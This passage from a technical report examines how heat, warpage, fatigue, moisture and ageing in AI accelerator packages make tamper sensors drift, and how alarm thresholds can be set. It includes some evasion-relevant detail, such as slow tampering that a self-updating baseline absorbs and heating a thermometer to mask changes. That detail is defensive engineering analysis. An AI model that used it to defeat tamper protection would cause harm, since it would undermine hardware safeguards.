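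| Soldering to the board | peak of 240–260 °C | 1–3 heatings | peak published, count estimated |
| Clamping | about 500 newtons | 1–5 fittings | estimated |
| Shipping and storage | −20 to 60 °C | 10–100 swings | estimated |
| Start from cold | 25 °C to 75–100 °C | 50–250 swings | estimated from cooling tests |
| Job stops and restarts | swings of 30–50 °C | 500–150,000 | estimated from failure rates |
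| Power swings within a training step | swings of 5–20 °C | about 16 million | estimated |

The temperature swings in the table are for the compute dies. The substrate and the rim of the package change temperature more slowly and by smaller amounts.

### Unequal expansion and warpage

Silicon expands very little when heated. *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation* (Liu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) gives its expansion as 2.6 parts per million per degree, compared with 17 for copper and 25 for solder. *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package*, by Yip, Tsai and colleagues at the chip designer MediaTek, gives about 15 for the substrate.

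The mismatch between silicon and substrate is therefore 12.4 parts per million per degree. If both warm by 80 °C, the difference in strain is

$$\varepsilon = \Delta\alpha\,\Delta T = 12.4 \times 10^{-6} \times 80 \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1 per cent. Across 30 millimetres, from the centre of the package to the edge of the silicon, the substrate would grow about 30 micrometres more than the silicon if nothing restrained it.

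The bumps between interposer and substrate in MediaTek's package are only 60 to 90 micrometres tall. If one end of a bump moved 30 micrometres sideways, the bump would lean by a third to a half of its height, and few solder joints would survive many such movements. The underfill prevents this by gluing the two layers together so that neither can slide. The stack bends instead, like the two-metal strip in an old thermostat. Engineers call this bending warpage and measure it as the height difference between the package's highest and lowest points.

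Design papers often estimate warpage with a formula for two bonded layers. In the notation of Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Floorplet*, it is

$$w(x) = \frac{t\,\Delta\alpha\,\Delta T}{2\lambda D}\left[\frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{\cosh(kx)-1}{k^2\cosh(kl)}\right].$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $w(x)$ is the vertical displacement at a distance $x$ from the centre.
- $t$ is the combined thickness of the two layers.
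- $\Delta\alpha$ is the difference between their expansion coefficients.
- $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature.
- $l$ is half the width of the bonded stack.
- $D$ is the stack's resistance to bending, in newton metres.
- $\lambda$ is its compliance, or how easily the bonded layers give way to the mismatch, in metres per newton.
- $k$ sets how quickly the shear between the layers fades with distance from the edge, in units of one over length.

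Sharma and colleagues use nearly the same formula but label $\lambda$ as thermal conductivity and $k$ as Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness). Those labels can't be right, because the formula would then not give a length. Anyone reusing it should take the definitions from Ephraim Suhir's older theory of bonded strips.

The layers that Lu and colleagues simulate, silicon 0.875 millimetres thick on a substrate 1.81 millimetres thick, give a rough example. With their stiffness values, $\lambda D$ is about 2.3 square millimetres and $k$ is about one per millimetre. At the edge, where $x = l = 30$ millimetres, the first term in the brackets is 450 square millimetres and the second is only about one, which is negligible. The same 80 °C change therefore moves the edge up or down by about 260 micrometres, nearly nine times the sideways mismatch. Because the first term contains $x^2$, the edge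 of a stack twice as wide moves about four times as far.

Measured packages bend less than this because stiffeners and lids hold them flatter. The MediaTek package was 85 millimetres square and had two interposers and a copper stiffener ring. One version had eight memory stacks, and the other had four, plus four blank pieces of silicon. TSMC's packages were 91 millimetres square.

| Package | Warpage at room temperature | Warpage at 240–250 °C |
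|---|---|---|
| MediaTek, eight memory stacks | 198 µm | 153 µm, opposite direction |
| MediaTek, four stacks and four blanks | 250 µm | 173 µm, opposite direction |
| TSMC, with lid | 65 µm | about 150 µm |
| TSMC, with stiffener ring | up to 200 µm | up to 120 µm |

The MediaTek packages bow one way when cold and the other way in the soldering oven. If the bending changed linearly between the two measurements, they would be flat at about 155 °C, so they are most bent in a cold warehouse and flatten as they warm up in use. The same linear estimate gives a change of 90–110 micrometres between 25 and 85 °C. This figure is rough because resins soften as they heat up, so the real curve isn't straight.

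Larger packages bend much more. Lu and colleagues simulated 16 dies on a substrate 200 millimetres square as it cooled from 200 to 85 °C, and the deformation ranged over about 2.1 millimetres. Their model had no lid or stiffener, so a real package of that size should bend less. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* reports that assembling a heat spreader from a flat plate and a separate stiffener keeps very large packages flatter.

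Sharma and colleagues use 150 micrometres as the maximum allowable warpage for a design. The eight-stack MediaTek package exceeded this at room temperature and still passed its qualification tests, so the figure is a design guideline rather than a point of failure. Such limits exist mainly so that every bump meets its pad during soldering. A sensor designer needs to know how much the package changes shape between enrolment and later use, which manufacturers rarely report.

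Most published work also treats the package as being at one temperature. In service, the compute dies are hotter than the memory and the rim. This uneven heating causes additional bending, so the package's shape depends partly on which dies are busy and can change when a new job starts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ATMPlace* that designers have largely overlooked warpage during operation. By rearranging the dies in simulated packages, they reduced this warpage by 5 to 27 per cent compared with two earlier layout methods.

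#### Reported problems in accelerators, 2024–2026

There is little public evidence of warping problems in commercial accelerators. The best-known case is Nvidia's Blackwell, which had a production problem in 2024. 3D InCites, a packaging industry site, relayed an allegation that unequal expansion among the dies, silicon bridges, interposer and board had caused warping and system failures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* describes a design fault that lowered the yield, which Nvidia reportedly fixed by changing the chip's top metal layers and bumps. A bump redesign is consistent with a stress problem but doesn't prove there was one.

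Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relays a report that Nvidia dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra over "manufacturing execution concerns". That phrase could refer to many problems besides warpage.

Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warpage in a sample that Intel displayed at a packaging conference in 2026. The sample was a demonstration of future packaging, not a product, and was 240 millimetres square, nearly three times as wide as MediaTek's package.

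### Damage that builds up over years

Repeated temperature swings wear out solder joints. The common lead-free solders melt at about 217 °C. 90 °C is about three-quarters of that temperature in kelvin, hot enough for them to deform slowly under load. Each swing deforms the joint a little more, until a crack forms and spreads. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI processor, notes that the movement grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, so the outermost joints are strained most. A sensor circuit in the interposer that connects to its mesh through bumps at the corners could lose contact while the mesh is intact, so bumps nearer the centre would be safer.

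Copper wires also fatigue, most of all where they cross from one material to another. Wires in the substrate that run beneath the edge of the silicon are most at risk. Hou and colleagues put six extra layers of copper wiring between the interposer and the substrate, partly to absorb the mismatch. A mesh in those layers would guard the package from below, but it would be exposed to the strain the layers are meant to absorb.

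Hu and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence on both kinds of fatigue. They tested daisy chains, circuits that pass a current through many connections in a row, so that one break stops the current. A daisy chain is electrically much like a simple continuity mesh. TSMC's chains ran through up to 100 of the small bumps under the dies, through hundreds of vertical connections in the silicon bridges, and through the highly stressed bumps at the corners. Their resistance had not changed significantly after 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C. However, a tamper mesh may be far longer than these chains, and a busy accelerator goes through far more temperature swings than the test did, although much smaller ones.

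#### Cracks and peeling

The underfill cracks at the corners of the interposer, where stress is concentrated. In Yip and colleagues' first tests, the MediaTek package with blank silicon cracked there within 200 cycles, while the one with eight memory stacks passed. Their simulated corner stresses differed by only 4 per cent. Most of the cracked units had unusually short bumps, and in simulation, reducing the bump height from 90 to 60 micrometres raised the corner stress by 16 per cent.

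MediaTek solved the problem by making the bumps taller and halving the interposer's thickness to 50 micrometres, which cut the simulated corner stress by 20 per cent. The redesigned package passed 1,000 cycles between −40 and 125 °C. The small margin between passing and failing suggests that ordinary manufacturing variation could make some packages much more prone to false alarms than others. This variation matters particularly for sensors in the substrate, because Yip and colleagues found that a crack in the underfill can continue into the substrate. A crack there could cut a mesh wire.

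Layers can also peel apart (delamination), often starting at an edge or where copper meets resin. Liu and colleagues simulated a burst of electrical signals lasting 300 trillionths of a second, too short for the heat to spread, and found stress concentrated where copper bumps meet the surrounding underfill. The simulation identifies weak spots but does not show how many bursts a joint can withstand. Delamination can disrupt any sensor that depends on a fixed gap or a good bond, including a capacitive foil and a sensing lid.

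A silicon sensor bonded to the back of the compute die, like the one in AMD's new Versal chips, expands by the same amount per degree as the die, so the bond is strained only when one is hotter than the other.

#### Creep and moisture

Polymers creep, or slowly change shape under a steady load, and they do so faster when warm. In an accelerator package, creep affects the adhesive under the lid or stiffener and the thermal material beneath the cooling plate. Repeated bending can also pump thermal paste out from between the surfaces, so the dies run hotter at the same power. Sensors in a lid, in a foil or against the cooling plate are the most exposed to these changes, because their position depends on how the soft layers settle.

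The same polymers absorb water from the air, mostly in storage, and lose it when the package runs hot. Water makes them swell and changes their electrical properties. In the soldering oven it turns to steam, which can force layers apart. The TSMC and MediaTek packages passed their tests after a level 4 moisture soak. Level 4 allows up to 72 hours in ordinary factory air between opening the sealed bag and soldering. Moisture enters from the outside, so it first reaches a foil around the sides or a mesh in the outer substrate. Silicon absorbs almost no water, but a sensor die still depends on the resin around its connections.

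#### Corrosion, electromigration and transistor ageing

Moisture combined with salts and a voltage corrodes metal. This can break a thin wire, or grow metal threads between neighbouring wires until they short. A tamper mesh is vulnerable because its wires are thin and close together, and a continuous monitor keeps a voltage on them for years. The outer substrate and any foil near a coolant fitting are the most exposed.

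The standard humidity test misses much of this risk. TSMC and MediaTek held their packages at 110 °C and 85 per cent humidity for 264 to 396 hours without applying a voltage. The results show that the materials tolerate damp heat, but they are little evidence of how a powered mesh would behave. A sensor designer would need to repeat the test with the monitoring circuit switched on.

Electromigration is the slow movement of metal atoms caused by a strong current. It affects the wires and bumps that carry power. At 0.8 volts, a typical supply for the dies, a 1,200-watt package draws 1,500 amperes. A tamper-sensing mesh carries very little current, so electromigration is unlikely to break it. However, if the measuring circuit shares power bumps with the compute dies, its supply could become noisy or fail as those bumps wear.

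Years of voltage and heat also age transistors by raising the voltage at which they switch on. This slows digital circuits and shifts the references that analogue circuits use for comparison. The damage is worst in the hot compute dies, which would probably hold the measuring circuit for a mesh in their top wiring layers. A circuit in the interposer below is hardly cooler, but it can use older, larger transistors that tolerate higher voltages. Electronics at the substrate's edge or on the board stay cooler, but their wires to the mesh are longer and must cross the stressed joints at the rim of the silicon.

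## How sensor readings drift and how far drift resembles tampering

Heat can change a tamper sensor's reading far more than a small attack does, but it usually shifts the whole mesh at once, whereas a drill disturbs one place. A monitor that separates the two patterns can therefore ignore much of heat's effect. It can't distinguish a wire that cracked from fatigue from one that someone cut, because both give the same reading. The most detailed public measurements come from a capacitive cover for circuit boards, which its designers heated to 60 °C, well below the temperature of a busy accelerator.

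The table gives the main effects on each type of sensor. Most entries are inferred from how the sensors work and have not been confirmed in an accelerator package.

| Sensor | Heat | Strain | Moisture | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity mesh | no effect while wires are whole | no effect while wires are whole | leakage can look like a short | cracks and corrosion break wires |
| Resistance mesh | large rise | very small rise | leakage lowers the reading | corrosion thins wires and raises it |
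| Capacitive mesh | values shift, mostly together | gap between electrodes changes | values rise | hardening or peeling shifts values for good |
| Reflected pulse | echoes arrive later and weaker | small shifts in timing | echoes arrive later | cracks add echoes |
| Radio | parts expand and fans change speed | parts move | materials absorb more of the signal | parts loosen and electronics drift |
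| Light sensor | false signal rises steeply | little effect | little effect | leakage current grows |
| Delay-based sensor in a die | speed changes | small change in speed | little effect | circuit slows |

### A copper mesh under heat and strain

The resistance of a copper wire depends on its temperature and on how far something stretches it. For small changes,

$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} \approx \alpha\,\Delta T + (1 + 2\nu)\,\varepsilon,$$

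where $\alpha$ is about 0.39 per cent per degree, $\varepsilon$ is the strain, and $\nu$ (about 0.34 for copper) describes how much a wire thins as it stretches.

If the factory enrols a mesh at 25 °C and the package later runs at 105 °C, the 80-degree rise increases the mesh's resistance by about 31 per cent. A strain of 0.1 per cent, roughly the mismatch between silicon and substrate over the same temperature change, adds only about 0.2 per cent, as much as half a degree of warming. Bending therefore has almost no effect on a resistance reading as long as the wire stays whole.

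Small damage has even less effect. A nick that removes half the width of a one-metre wire over a length of 0.3 millimetres raises the wire's resistance by 0.03 per cent, the same as warming the wire by less than a tenth of a degree. To detect such a nick from resistance alone, the circuit would need to know the wire's average temperature to within a tenth of a degree.

If the circuit compares two halves of the mesh and one is 10 degrees hotter than the other, the two halves still differ by nearly 4 per cent, over 100 times the effect of the nick. This difference also depends on which dies are busy, so a single correction at the factory can't remove it.

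Thales' *Mesh Sensor* is a circuit block that chip designers can buy and build into their own chips. It monitors a resistive mesh through 16 inputs, each with a low and a high alarm threshold. The circuit is rated for chip temperatures from −40 to 125 °C, but the rating does not cover the mesh. Over that range, the resistance of a copper mesh would change by nearly two-thirds of its room-temperature value, so without temperature compensation the two thresholds would have to be at least that far apart.

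### Cracked wires and cut wires

A continuity check registers any broken wire as an open circuit and cannot show what broke it. A fatigue crack a few micrometres wide or a failed solder joint stops the current as completely as a drill hole.

Readings from before the break might help distinguish fatigue from drilling. Fatigue thins a wire gradually, so its resistance should rise a little over many heating cycles, while a drill cuts the wire instantly. But a crack is much shorter than the nick in the example above, and ordinary temperature changes would hide its effect on resistance until the wire had almost broken.

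Readings taken after the break can also help. A cracked wire may reconnect when a temperature change bends the package and presses the broken ends together, so a fault that comes and goes with temperature suggests a crack. But this evidence comes too late if the monitor erases its keys at the first open circuit.

Cracks can form before a device enters service. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) reports a few outlying capacitance readings from new covers. It attributes them to tiny cracks in the copper, which formed when the flaps at the edges of the cover were folded around a tight bend.

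### A capacitive cover at −20 to 60 °C

Immler and colleagues designed their cover to work without a battery. The cover is a flexible circuit, 140 millimetres square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick, that fits over a circuit board. Two layers of 16 electrodes cross inside it, separated by 12 micrometres of polyimide (a heat-resistant plastic). One layer transmits a signal and the other receives it.

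The 256 crossings each have a capacitance of about 50 picofarads. The circuit takes the transmitting electrodes in pairs and measures the difference between the two capacitances in each pair. This gives 128 measuring points, from which the circuit derives a secret key. The differences are at most about 132 femtofarads, or less than 0.3 per cent of a single capacitance. The paper expresses them in units of 13.2 attofarads, so they range from −10,000 to 10,000 units.

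The researchers measured 115 covers in a temperature-controlled room to find out how much the covers differ from one another. For the temperature test, they put only three covers and one measuring board in a climate chamber and varied the temperature between −20 and 60 °C in steps of 10 °C.

The 256 capacitances rose and fell together, so consistently that Immler and colleagues suggest using them as a rough thermometer. The differences between them changed much less, and large differences changed more than small ones. Simple arithmetic explains why. If heat raises two capacitances $C_1$ and $C_2$ by the same fraction $\beta$, their difference becomes

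$$(1+\beta)C_1 - (1+\beta)C_2 = (1+\beta)(C_1 - C_2).$$

The difference grows by the same fraction as the capacitances, so a large one moves further and one near zero hardly moves.

The circuit reduces the drift further by subtracting the average of the 16 differences that share a pair of transmitting electrodes. In one such group, which the paper calls representative, the remaining drift was less than 130 units. The designers made each key interval about 500 units wide to allow for this drift and for random noise. The stored helper data place each enrolled value in the middle of its interval, so the value can move about 250 units either way before it gives a wrong symbol.

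#### Drift compared with drilled holes

Immler and colleagues then drilled holes in several covers and counted the measuring points whose readings had shifted too far. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. Cutting the transmitting electrode affects 16 points and cutting the receiving electrode affects eight. One point is common to both, so a hole should disturb at least 23.

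| Condition of the cover | Disturbed points out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Intact, −20 to 60 °C | typically fewer than 3 to 5 |
| One 0.3 mm hole | at least 23 expected; 47 and 127 on two covers |
| One 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 |
| One 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 |

An unrepaired hole is easy to distinguish from temperature drift because it disturbs at least four times as many points. After a repair, the difference is only a few points. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the researchers averaged 200 readings to remove noise from the drilling results. With normal noise, some of the drilled covers would probably have shown more disturbed points.

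The original capacitances provide a further check, because heat moves all 256 of them together but a hole shifts some by more than 15 per cent relative to the average. Even the repaired 0.3-millimetre hole showed clearly in these readings. In an accelerator, this check would work less well if one part of the mesh were much hotter than another.

The system also has a continuity check, which runs first. The researchers had to switch it off to study covers with cut electrodes, because it would have detected the damage at once, as it would a fatigue crack. The key calculation can tolerate a few wrong points, but a single broken wire fails the continuity check, so the cover's resistance to temperature drift doesn't prevent false alarms from fatigue cracks.

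#### The ageing test

Immler and colleagues aged the covers by drying them at 110 °C and less than 10 per cent humidity, exposing them to 90 °C at 85 per cent humidity, and drying them again. They repeated this several times and measured the covers between steps. Most points returned to within 30 units of their original values, a much smaller change than the 130 units of temperature drift. They don't state how long each step lasted or how many covers they aged, so the result can't be converted into years of service.

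The only points that aged badly were in the flaps. In a finished product, a coating or resin would hold the flaps in place, but the researchers left it out so that they could remove the covers and measure them. The loose flaps could then move as the material expanded. This result is encouraging for a mesh embedded in a package, which has no loose parts. However, the bond that holds such a mesh also forces it to stretch with the silicon and substrate around it, and the test didn't reproduce that strain.

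The team left the measuring circuit out of the ageing test because they planned to replace it with a custom chip. The test therefore shows how the foil ages, but not how the whole sensor ages.

### The reanalysis of the same data

Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, reanalysed the data from these covers and reported much larger drift. Between 20 and 60 °C, the largest shift was 1,500 units, and most points stayed within 700 units of their starting values. Immler and colleagues had reported drift of less than 130 units. Both papers subtract the group averages first, so this step doesn't explain the difference.

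The two papers' figures probably differ because they describe different sets of points. The 130 figure comes from one group of 16, while Garb and colleagues plotted the whole cover. Large differences drift more than small ones, so a group with mostly small differences would look unusually stable. Neither paper reconciles the figures, but a rough calculation supports this explanation.

Garb and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the differences grew by 207 units, about 9 per cent of its normal value of 2,241, as the temperature rose from 0 to 60 °C. If all of this growth comes from the scaling effect described above, heating a cover from 20 to 60 °C would increase every difference by about 6 per cent. A typical difference would move by about 140 units, close to the figure in the first paper, and one at the 10,000-unit limit would move by about 620. Scaling can therefore account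 for nearly all of the 700-unit range.

It can't account for a shift of 1,500 units. Immler and colleagues mention a few points that behaved erratically as the temperature changed. In this test too, the covers had no resin to hold their flaps, so flap movement is a plausible cause of the largest shifts, though neither paper confirms it.

The same calculation casts some doubt on the count of three to five disturbed points. With a 6 per cent increase, about nine of the 128 points would move more than 250 units and leave their intervals, slightly more than the eight that the repaired hole disturbed. On this estimate, counting wrong points could not distinguish a warm, intact cover from a cool one with a repaired hole.

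The pattern of the changes could still distinguish a hole from heat. A hole disturbs whole groups of points that share an electrode, while scaling from heat affects the largest differences wherever they are. Garb and colleagues also found that a hole widened the spread of values by 787 units, nearly four times as much as heat did. A circuit that measures its own temperature could correct for most of the scaling, because the scaling is predictable.

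They limited their final design to between 5 and 35 °C, a much narrower range than in the original test, so that the key could be recovered reliably but not by someone who had drilled through the cover. This range is adequate for many hardware security modules (HSMs), but an accelerator exceeds 35 °C under any substantial load.

### Reflected pulses

In reflected-pulse monitoring, a warm insulator usually slows the pulse, and warm copper weakens it. In a typical circuit-board resin, a pulse takes about 13 nanoseconds to travel down a one-metre wire and back. If 80 degrees of heating raised the resin's $\varepsilon$ by 2 per cent, a plausible amount, the last echo would arrive about 130 picoseconds late. This is close to the smallest interval that Götte and Scheuermann's circuit can resolve.

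Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) reports that the circuit it describes could pick up temperature changes, as well as the small variations between copies of the same mesh. Uniform warming delays all the echoes in proportion to their distance along the wire, whereas damage creates an additional echo at one point. In a package with hot and cool areas, the delays would be less regular and harder to correct.

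The monitor triggers a data wipe only if enough measurements in a row show a significant change. This prevents false alarms from brief electrical noise, but not from heat, since a package can stay warm for days.

Götte and Scheuermann prepared about 120 test specimens, all ordinary four-layer circuit boards. The guide to their published data describes calibration runs and repeated measurements but no temperature test, so it gives no false-alarm rate for a device that heats and cools. The design is promising because it measures where a change occurs, but its drift is still largely unknown.

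A fatigue crack would also add an echo. The echo's position might suggest fatigue, for instance if the break lay under the edge of a die, where strain is greatest. An attacker could drill there too, so the position would not prove the cause.

### Radio waves in a running computer

The longest published test of drift in a working computer used radio waves. For *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues placed two antennas inside a server and compared the signal between them with a reference measurement. For 10 days, they switched the processors between idle and full load about every three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20 °C. A robot repeatedly lowered a needle one millimetre thick through 117 holes in the lid to simulate tampering.

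The readings closely followed the processor load and jumped when fans started. They moved back towards their earlier values when the load fell, so much of the drift was reversible. When the needle was inside, the changes from the load and the needle partly added together. A sensor's margin against false alarms therefore depends on what the machine is doing.

To reduce the drift, the researchers took 300 readings under random loads before the test began and discarded the 30 per cent of radio frequencies that varied most. They needed no examples of tampering to do this. With laboratory equipment, the system then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions without any false alarms. With cheap radio chips, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

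Staat and colleagues had no false alarms because they set the threshold so that no reading from the untouched server would exceed it. The experiment shows that a threshold could separate most needle insertions from 10 days of normal operation, but not how often a threshold fixed in advance would cause a false alarm. The researchers also note that they didn't cover ageing, or the humidity, vibration, shocks and wider temperature range a system might meet in the supply chain.

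A sensor can raise false alarms if enrolment leaves out a normal operating state. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) set a threshold that produced no false alarms for a desktop computer with its fan off. When they turned the fan on, about 83 per cent of the readings from the untouched computer exceeded the threshold.

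Raising the threshold removed these false alarms, but the system then missed 77 per cent of needle insertions, up from 24 per cent. The researchers had more success with a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. They adjusted the reflectors while the fan was running to minimise the effect of its movement on the signal. With the original type of threshold, the false-alarm rate fell to 2.4 per cent and the system missed 20 per cent of insertions.

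A rate of 2.4 per cent is still far too high for continuous monitoring, because at one reading a second it would produce about 2,000 false readings a day. An accelerator package contains no fan, but a short factory enrolment could miss some of its other normal states, such as a sudden change from idle to full load or an unusual combination of busy and idle dies.

### Sensors inside the dies

Many voltage and temperature sensors time a signal as it passes through a chain of transistors, since an abnormal voltage or temperature changes the signal's speed. *NonSense* (2026) points out that such circuits generally respond to voltage, temperature and ageing. A single reading therefore can't show which of the three caused a change. A slower signal might come from a deliberate voltage glitch, a sudden increase in the accelerator's own power demand, or several years of wear.

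The speed of a change gives some indication of its cause. Ageing takes months, die temperature changes over milliseconds to seconds, and a glitch attack may last less than a microsecond. However, changes in an accelerator's own load can also disturb its supply voltage within a microsecond, so they are harder to distinguish from an attack than ageing or temperature changes are.

Even in darkness, a silicon light sensor passes a small current, which roughly doubles with every 10 degrees of heating. An 80-degree rise therefore increases it about 250-fold, so a sensor with a threshold set at room temperature could report light inside a sealed package that is only hot. To correct for this, the circuit could subtract the current of an identical sensor placed under an opaque metal layer, provided both sensors were at the same temperature.

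### From 60 °C to a working accelerator

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions inside an accelerator package, where the dies may average 75 to 100 °C and hot spots can exceed 100 °C.

| Experiment | Temperature | Sample | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immler and colleagues, temperature | −20 to 60 °C | three covers, one board | uniform, slow heating |
| Immler and colleagues, ageing | 90 °C damp, 110 °C dry | number of covers not stated | circuit not aged |
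| Götte and Scheuermann | no temperature test described | about 120 specimens | no false-alarm rate under heat |
| Staat and colleagues | processor swings above 20 °C | one server, 10 days | no ageing or humidity |
| Shaygan Tabar and colleagues | no temperature test | one desktop computer | fan was the only disturbance |

If capacitive drift follows the same trend as at lower temperatures, heating a cover from 20 to 100 °C would increase each difference by about 12 per cent, twice as much as heating it to 60 °C. About 47 of the 128 points would leave their intervals, as many as Immler and colleagues counted on one of their drilled covers. A temperature correction could remove most of this drift if the trend stayed regular, but resins soften as they heat up, so the trend may become irregular.

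Uneven heating is harder to correct. A climate chamber warms the whole cover equally, so the two capacitances in a pair change together. Near the edge of a compute die, however, the temperature might fall by 30 °C over 10 millimetres, so neighbouring wires in the cover, which are 0.2 millimetres apart, would differ by about 0.6 °C. If each capacitance changes by 0.05 per cent per degree, a plausible value for a polymer, this difference would shift the reading by more than 1,000 units. Subtracting the group average would help only if the whole group shifted by a similar amount.

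An accelerator's temperature can also change during a measurement. The circuit built by Immler and colleagues needs at least 38 milliseconds to scan the cover, or 384 milliseconds with the averaging it uses at start-up. If no heat escaped, a sudden 1,000-watt increase in power could heat the dies by up to 19 °C in 38 milliseconds. The first and last readings of a scan could therefore be taken at noticeably different temperatures, even though the calculation treats them as simultaneous.

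Electrical interference could add to these errors. The cover's receiving electrodes carry only a few billionths of an ampere, while the power supply of a 1,200-watt package carries about 1,500 amperes. Garb and colleagues report that capacitive measurements are unreliable without a copper shield, and a shield designed for an ordinary circuit board may not be enough here. They also describe a smaller measuring chip, about five millimetres square, that would fit in a package more easily than the laboratory circuit. This chip is faster but less accurate, so the drift and noise figures from the larger circuit probably don't apply to it.

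Makers of HSMs avoid many of these problems by keeping their products cool. Immler and colleagues cite an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for IBM's 4765 security module. They add that devices with battery-powered monitors are more prone to false alarms in transit, so manufacturers typically use priority shipping and insulated boxes with gel packs. Some modules treat excessive heat as an attack. Garb and colleagues cite an HP Atalla module that generates a tamper event above 100 °C, a temperature parts of a healthy accelerator could reach in normal use.

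## Choosing the alarm rule

Random noise is easier to allow for than drift when setting an alarm threshold. With a threshold about seven standard deviations from the normal reading, noise causes a false alarm in only one accelerator in 10,000 over five years. Drift can move the reading much of the way to that threshold, and most remedies for drift hide some tampering, delay the alarm or leave part of the package unguarded.

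### From a lifetime target to a single reading

The limit for permanent lockouts is 0.05 per cent of accelerators over five years, from all causes. A designer might allot a fifth of this, or 1 in 10,000, to random noise and keep the rest for drift, cracked wires and faulty electronics. A monitor that takes one reading a second takes about 158 million in five years, so the chance of a false alarm per reading can be at most

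$$\frac{10^{-4}}{1.58\times10^{8}} \approx 6\times10^{-13},$$

or about 6 in 10 trillion. If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) and the error in each reading is independent of the others, the threshold must be 7.1 standard deviations from the normal reading. It rises to 7.2 if the monitor checks for changes in both directions.

The threshold can be much lower if the monitor waits for three high readings in a row before raising an alarm. The chance of three independent errors is the cube of the chance of one, so a single reading can be allowed to exceed the threshold almost once in 10,000 times, which requires a threshold of only 3.8 standard deviations.

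| Rule | Threshold at one reading a second | Threshold at 1,000 readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| One high reading | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Three high readings in a row | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| One high reading at any of 128 points | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Three in a row at any one of 128 points | 4.1 | 4.6 |

Taking a thousand times as many readings raises the threshold by less than one standard deviation. A designer can therefore read the sensor every millisecond and still wait for three high readings, which delays the alarm by only a few milliseconds. But readings so close together are more likely to share the same error, and each is noisier because the circuit has less time to measure.

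The lower threshold also helps detect small, lasting changes. A shift of six standard deviations would cross the 7.1 threshold in only about one reading in seven. At one reading a second, the rule of three would usually catch it in three seconds, but would miss a disturbance that lasted only one or two readings.

All these thresholds depend heavily on the noise estimate. If the noise in service is 10 per cent higher than the designer measured, a threshold set at 7.1 standard deviations is actually at about 6.5, and the lifetime chance of a false alarm rises from 0.01 per cent to nearly 0.9 per cent.

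Drift is a bigger problem than independent noise because it shifts many readings in the same direction. Suppose a warm package shifts the reading by two standard deviations for a day. With the 7.1 threshold, the chance of a false alarm that day is about 1.5 per cent. With the rule of three and its 3.8 threshold, the monitor would raise about four false alarms. The rule of three works better against independent noise, but its lower threshold leaves less room for drift.

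A safer threshold adds the two margins:

$$T = d + z\sigma,$$

where $d$ is the largest drift that the designer expects, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $z$ comes from the table. The monitor will miss most tampering that changes the reading by less than $T$, so reducing $d$ is usually better than allowing for it.

### Comparing sensors and correcting for temperature

Comparing two similar sensors removes any drift they share. Immler and colleagues make this comparison in their capacitive cover before the signal reaches the amplifier. They drive the two transmitting electrodes in a pair with opposite voltages, so the currents through equal capacitances cancel, and any remaining current is proportional to the difference between the capacitances. A small error in the amplifier therefore can't create a false difference, as it could if the circuit measured two large values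 and subtracted them.

The cancellation also hides damage that affects both sensors equally. When the researchers drilled a hole that cut one electrode of a pair, that group of measurements changed by more than 10,000 units. When they widened the hole to cut the other electrode too, the change fell to just under 4,000. Subtracting the group average removes more of the drift but also makes damage harder to detect. Garb and colleagues found that a drilled hole increased the spread of the readings by 3,295 units before this step and by only 787 after it.

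The cover's separate check on the individual capacitances helps to close this gap, and would have detected the widened hole.

A thermometer allows a more direct correction. If the reading changes by $\beta$ per degree, the circuit can subtract $\beta(T - T_0)$, where $T$ is the current temperature and $T_0$ is now the temperature at enrolment. *Physically Unclonable Function using Initial Waveform of Ring Oscillators* (2016) describes this approach on a programmable chip. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates whose frequency falls as it warms. The chip's identifying code changed roughly in proportion to temperature. The count from a separate oscillator nearby did too, so that oscillator could serve as the thermometer. The slope differed between oscillators and between chips, so a factory would have to calibrate each package separately.

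The correction depends on an accurate temperature measurement. In the capacitive cover, the largest differences drift by roughly 15 units per degree, so a five-degree error leaves about 75 units of drift uncorrected. An attacker might also heat or cool the thermometer so that the correction hides a real change. Using several thermometers and checking them against the accelerator's power draw would make this harder.

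The cover might not need a thermometer to correct for heat. If heat raises all its capacitances by the same fraction, the circuit can divide each difference by the average capacitance from the same scan, which cancels the scaling. This would not correct for hot spots.

### Filters and self-updating baselines

Averaging reduces noise by a factor of the square root of the number of readings. Immler and colleagues measured noise of 130 units in single readings, 39 when they averaged ten, and 29 when they averaged twenty, which closely matches the theory. However, averaging twenty readings takes their circuit 768 milliseconds and doesn't remove drift that lasts longer than that.

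For slow drift, a designer can let the baseline follow the reading. After each reading $x_t$, the monitor updates its baseline $b_t$ by a small fraction $\lambda$ of the difference:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \lambda\,(x_t - b_{t-1}).$$

A baseline that adapts to recent readings removes the effects of seasons and ageing, but it can also absorb slow tampering. If an attacker changes the reading by a steady amount $r$ each second, the gap between reading and baseline settles at about $r/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the baseline adapts. The alarm never goes off if this gap stays below the threshold. For example, a baseline that adapts over about a day would absorb a change of up to 7.1 standard deviations a day, or more than 200 in a month.

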